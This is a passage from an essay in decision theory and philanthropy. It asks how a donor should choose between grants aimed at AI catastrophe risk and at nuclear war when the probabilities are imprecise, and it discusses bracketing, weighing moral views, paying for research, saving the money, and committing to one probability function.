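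A donor who cares only about what humans lose can set *x* near zero and return to debating probabilities and side effects. For the impartial donor, better forecasts of AI catastrophe and nuclear war would not close this gap. To rank grant A first, that donor would also need a reason to exclude every function on which AI systems would create nearly as much value in the future as people would. Finding such a reason would require knowing far more about what these systems would value and whether they would have experiences.

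## Choosing when the rules permit several causes

A donor who can rank neither grant first may fund either one, but the rules don't help the donor choose between them. Splitting the $10 million or tossing a coin can rule out a third option, as with the food stockpile, but doesn't show which of the two grants is better. The donor can still base the decision on fewer consequences, consult other moral views, pay for more evidence, wait, or pick one probability function and keep using it.

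### Setting aside the unclear consequences

Most people would choose to provide mosquito nets rather than grant wishes to sick children, even after hearing that nobody can compare the long-run effects of the two. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this reaction into a decision rule called bracketing, which sets the unclear effects aside.

One version of Mogensen's example has three beneficiaries: a child whom bed nets would save from malaria, a sick child who would be granted a wish, and future generations.

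| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor pays for the wish, and a chance of anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. The wish is then worth 6 on every probability function, while the nets are worth between −60 and 15 depending on the function, so maximality permits both. The difficulty comes entirely from future generations. If they are left out, the nets are worth 10 and the wish 1.

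Bracketing has two versions. The bottom-up version considers each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. The top-down version looks for groups whose combined welfare gives a clear answer, and counts only those for which adding anyone else would make the answer unclear. One option ranks above another if it is better for at least one of these groups and the other option is better for none of them.

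We choose the nets under both versions, but the versions give different results in the next example, where a coin may be biased to any degree. The numbers in each cell are the welfare of three people, Ann, Ben and Cara.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option Y | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Ann is better off with X however the coin lands. The better option for Ben and for Cara depends on the coin's unknown bias, so the bottom-up version leaves them both out and chooses X because it is better for Ann. But Y produces a total of 20 and X only 11, whichever way the coin lands. The top-down version keeps all three people and chooses Y, and Kollin and colleagues prefer it for that reason.

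*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize in the August 2026 competition, defends the bottom-up version. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann can object to Y, while Ben and Cara, given the donor's beliefs, have no objection to either option. The top-down version pools Ann with Ben and Cara, and so overrides the only person with a complaint.

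The essay supports this with the example of an infinite line of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, including negative levels. If everyone gains 100 units, each person is better off but the list of levels stays the same, so anyone who looks only at the list will find no improvement.

That case shows that when the numbers are infinite, totals can fail to reflect what happens to individuals. It gives less support to Ann's complaint, because the totals in her case are finite and known. If the donor chooses X, either Ben or Cara will have lost 20 units once the coin lands, while Ann loses only 1 if the donor chooses Y. Ignoring the larger complaint because we don't yet know whose it will be seems a poor way to respect people.

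Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, because each comparison may set aside different people. Someone who followed such a ranking one trade at a time could end up with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole plans. They first discard any plan that the donor would at some point have a clear overall reason to abandon, then apply bracketing only to the plans that remain.

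### People who may never exist

Two of the competition's judges, Clifton and DiGiovanni, also coauthored the bracketing paper. Clifton found the defense of the bottom-up version compelling but doubted that it would guide real choices, and DiGiovanni agreed.

Clifton's worry involves someone like Alice, who will have a happy life if the donor chooses one act and will never exist if the donor chooses the other. If never existing counts as zero welfare, Alice favors the first act. Either grant would change who is born, so vast numbers of possible people would favor each grant, and the total would be as unclear as before. The top-down version has a similar problem, because one group could consist of happy people who will exist only if the donor funds grant A, and another of those who will exist only if the donor funds grant N.

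Impartial Partially replies that someone who never exists has no welfare level at all, not even zero. Still, if Alice would suffer terribly, that is a reason not to create her. Suppose the act that would create Alice would also save a living person, Mel, from malaria, and nobody can say how likely Alice is to suffer. Impartial Partially accepts that it is then permissible either to act or not to act. This answer is coherent, but it doesn't help a donor whose grants might each create many people like Alice.

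One response is to treat places and times as the beneficiaries. A region of Earth in the year 2300 might contain a happy person after either grant, and we can't say which grant makes that more likely, so we set the region aside when comparing them. Clifton thinks this version is more likely to guide choices, but admits that places don't seem to matter morally. Michael St Jules would keep people as the beneficiaries and match people who would exist after one act with similar people who would exist after the other, perhaps by their shared ancestry. But it is hard to see why one person's interests should depend on another's, however closely related they are.

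### Counting only people now alive

Suppose the donor finds an acceptable way to set aside everyone not yet born. Suppose also that each grant removes 1 part in 100,000 of the risk it targets, as in case 1. This figure and the other inputs in the table are illustrative.

| | Chance this century | Deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 1% to 20% | 8 billion | 800 to 16,000 |
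| Grant N | 5% to 20% | 1 billion | 500 to 2,000 |

The nuclear range is far above the earlier 0.05% to 0.5% because it now covers any nuclear war that kills a billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. If the two chances vary independently, grant A saves 800 lives and grant N saves 2,000 under one probability function, while under another they save 16,000 and 500, so the grants are incomparable. Grant A ranked higher in case 1, which used the same fractions and no side effects. Setting aside the far future therefore removes a ranking in this example.

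Published figures suggest the comparison is this close. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 4%, just below the donor's range. Ruhl's figure for any nuclear war is about 1% a year. At that rate, the donor's range implies that between about one in ten and two in five such wars would kill a billion people. If the superforecasters' median estimates for both risks are right, each grant would save a few hundred lives, and which one saves more again depends on whether a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% or 20% of humanity.

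The AI row probably overstates deaths, since people might survive a permanent loss of control. Both rows also overstate the benefit to people now alive, few of whom would still be living when a catastrophe struck in 2090. This second overstatement would be smaller for grant A if the danger from AI comes sooner.

Greaves and MacAskill's lower limit for AI safety work is 0.001 lives per $100, or 100 lives for $10 million. In the table, Grant A saves at least eight times as many, but their figure also counts future lives.

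So far we have added up the effects on everyone alive, but with both versions of bracketing we also look at individuals and smaller groups. This matters because some people are much less likely than others to die in a nuclear war. For example, someone in a remote country might have a 3% chance of dying if a war happened. Their overall chance of dying in a nuclear war is then at most 0.6% (3% of 20%), while their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is at least 1%, so Grant A is better for them on every function. If a nuclear war were equally likely to kill anyone, the comparison would be as unclear for each person as for the total, and neither version would rank the grants.

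Nobody gains more from grant N on every probability function, because even someone certain to die in a nuclear war gains more from grant A on the function that assigns 20% to AI catastrophe and 5% to nuclear war. Both versions of bracketing therefore rank grant A first, based on what it does for the people whom nuclear war threatens least. Few donors would accept that as a reason to pass over grant N.

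That ranking also depends on grant A having no harmful side effects. As in case 1, if each year of delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point, bringing AI forward by a little over five minutes would cancel grant A's smallest benefit. A donor who can't rule this out doesn't know whether grant A is better for anyone than doing nothing.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favors near-term work over attempts to shape the far future. For example, at GiveWell's 2018 cost, $10 million spent on malaria nets would save about 2,230 children, more than grant N saves on any function in the table. A donor who counts only living people and could buy nets instead should therefore not fund grant N, though nets and grant A remain incomparable. The nets' advantage over grant N is small and disappears if saving a child costs $5,000 or more.

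Near-term work can have the same problem when the donor counts animals. In Clifton's example, a campaign against eating meat spares farmed animals but may also increase the number of wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. The effects on farmed and wild animals give the donor opposing reasons, and the total effect is unclear. Bracketing then permits the donor to run the campaign or not.

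### Letting other moral views decide

When impartial concern for consequences doesn't settle which cause a donor should choose, the donor's other moral views may. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, applies bracketing to moral views instead of beneficiaries.

DiGiovanni gives the example of kicking a puppy. The cruelty might shock a bystander who works in AI safety into working harder, and nobody can say whether that would be good for the world. Impartial consequentialism then seems to give no reason to condemn the kick. Most people also believe in following their conscience, but this doesn't settle the matter if moral views are combined in the usual way, by averaging the values they assign to an act, weighted by confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has 90% confidence in impartial consequentialism, on which sparing the puppy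 has a value anywhere from −100 to 100, and 10% in following conscience, on which it has a value of 10. The average runs from −89 to 91, so it's still unclear whether sparing the puppy is better.

DiGiovanni instead looks for the largest groups of views that together give a clear verdict, and sets the other views aside. In this case only conscience remains, and it forbids the kick. Choosing whichever act the most credible views permit would be simpler, but it ignores the stakes. Under that method, a diner who is 51% confident that shrimp hardly matter would eat them for a small pleasure, however terrible the harm if the other view were right. DiGiovanni's method still weighs the stakes among the remaining views.

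The method works well in cases of obvious cruelty, but most moral views give little reason to choose one respectable grant over another. Some do, however. For example, someone who thinks people should first repair dangers they helped to create might fund grant A if they made a fortune in AI, or grant N if they are a citizen of a nuclear-armed country.

DiGiovanni thinks the method probably favors near-term work, because bracketing consequences is itself a moral view that we have some reason to follow. A donor might object that views favoring long-run work have astronomically higher stakes and should win even if they are given little weight. DiGiovanni answers that the two kinds of stakes are not on the same scale. A 50% probability that a fair coin will land heads has much better support than a 50% probability that AI will disempower humanity. But the donor may already have allowed for the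 weak support by giving the long-run view little weight, and it isn't obvious why the same weakness should also reduce the stakes.

DiGiovanni would follow long-run views when doing so takes little away from near-term causes, such as when a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs advice.

The result can also depend on how a person counts views. In an example by Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer finds a dangerous design flaw and can either tell the press or report it internally. Both acts are permissible if the engineer's beliefs count as two moral views, but only one is permissible if each view is split in two and its weight is divided between the parts. DiGiovanni leaves this problem to future work.

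### Paying for research first

The donor could spend part of the $10 million on evidence about the input that prevents a ranking. In the calculation for living people, grant A would rank first if the lowest chance of AI catastrophe rose from 1% to above 2.5%, or if the highest chance of a billion-death nuclear war fell from 20% to below 8%. Both changes are smaller than the one required in case 2, where the lowest chance of AI catastrophe had to exceed 10%.

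With a single probability function, the donor can calculate what a study is worth by averaging the value of the best choice after each possible result and subtracting the value of the best choice available now. With a representor, this calculation gives a different answer for each function. Worse, the donor may not know what to choose after seeing the result.

The earlier example of influence shows why. Outsiders can influence either AI companies or nuclear-armed governments, the credence that it is the companies ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and a grant aimed at the right group is worth 10 units. A study that is certain to identify that group lets the donor gain 10 units, before subtracting the study's cost, on every probability function. Without the study, neither grant has an expected value above 9 units on any function. If returns are proportional to spending, the study is therefore the best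 use of the money as long as it costs less than $1 million.

If the study is right only 80% of the time, following its advice is worth 8 units on every function. Funding grant A straight away is worth 9 on the function where the credence is 0.9, so the study no longer ranks above grant A, even if it is free. If the study points to the governments, the credence that it is the companies falls from 0.9 to 0.69 on one function and from 0.1 to 0.03 on another, so the grants are still incomparable. The study's value then depends on an arbitrary choice that the donor hasn't made yet. The study would have to be right more than 90% of the time to guarantee that it settles the matter.

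Bracketing complicates this further, because new information can change which beneficiaries a donor is clueless about. Kollin and colleagues suspect that their rule for plans may not recommend gathering such information even when doing so seems clearly worthwhile.

DiGiovanni said in the *AMA* that enough information and good theory could in principle end our cluelessness about the very long run, without anyone having to observe the far future. But the theory would have to cover an enormous number of interacting causes. Advanced AI might overcome this difficulty, or we may never be able to learn some of the relevant facts. DiGiovanni guessed that we are slowly getting better at predicting the very long run, because we can now watch AI develop.

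None of this favors either cause in advance. It favors studying whichever question has an affordable answer.

### Saving the money or building capacity

The donor could also keep the money until the choice is clearer. Magnus Vinding makes the fullest case for this. He would fund research that improves our estimates and build up money and capable people who can later work on whatever looks best. New ideas have reversed old verdicts before, and he thinks this record counts most against projects that depend on one causal story and least against resources that people can redirect after the next discovery.

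Someone might worry that the donor's future self, or whoever inherits the money, will care less about doing good. Vinding replies that in long-term studies, people's core values stay fairly stable through adulthood and their concern for others tends to grow with age.

DiGiovanni objects that building capacity has side effects as hard to judge as those of any other work. Even if the extra time and money lead the donor to a project that clearly does good, that project may not be better, on every function, than what the donor would otherwise have done.

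Vinding answers that large uncertain effects weaken the case for a strategy but don't eliminate it. His answer depends on his view that one option can be preferable to a degree, even when it isn't better on every probability function. DiGiovanni replies that the degrees would be too vague to use. The objection about uncertain effects seems stronger against recruiting people, who will go on to do things nobody planned, than against leaving money in a bank account.

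Waiting also risks being too late. If $10 million grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $16.3 million in ten years. If later money does as much good per dollar as money now, waiting is better only if the chance that the opportunity has gone by then is below 39%. A donor who expects dangerous AI within a decade may well think the chance is higher than that for grant A. Crisis lines will probably still need money in ten years, so saving suits a donor interested in nuclear risk better. In both cases, the evidence may not give a precise value for this chance either.

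### Keeping to one probability function

Finally, the donor could pick one function from the representor and use it for every decision, updating it as evidence comes in. This helps when decisions interact. Suppose that in March a charity proposes a project that gains 6 units if outsiders can influence AI companies and loses 4 if they can influence governments. In September another charity proposes the reverse. Each project's expected value ranges from −3 to 5 units across the representor, so the donor may turn down either one. But a donor who turns down both gives up a certain gain of 2 units. Under every function, at least one of the projects has a positive expected value, so a donor who keeps to one function will never reject both.

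Planning ahead can prevent the same loss. Kollin and colleagues favor a rule by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz called wise choice. It permits a plan only if the donor would never have a reason to abandon it partway and no other such plan ends better. Suppose the donor gives up grant A for grant N, and then N for a version of grant A that is 5% smaller. The rules permit each swap separately, but wise choice forbids the pair because the donor could have kept the original grant. The donor can follow wise choice without picking a favorite function, but has to keep all the related offers in view, whereas someone who has picked a function can judge each offer as it comes.

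Kollin and colleagues doubt that consequentialists have any reason to follow a plan just because they adopted it earlier. This objection has less force against keeping to one probability function, since maximality and E-admissibility both permit whatever is best on that function. Levi would add that the donor is not obliged to use the same function twice.

The drawback is that one arbitrary pick can determine where a donor gives for life. In case 2, a donor who picks the function that is worst for grant A will fund nuclear work every year, while someone with the same evidence who picks the opposite extreme will always fund AI work. Picking from the middle of the ranges would be more sensible, though the evidence doesn't favor the middle over the extremes. A donor who settles on 5% for AI catastrophe should still tell anyone who asks that the evidence supports a range of 1% to 20%.
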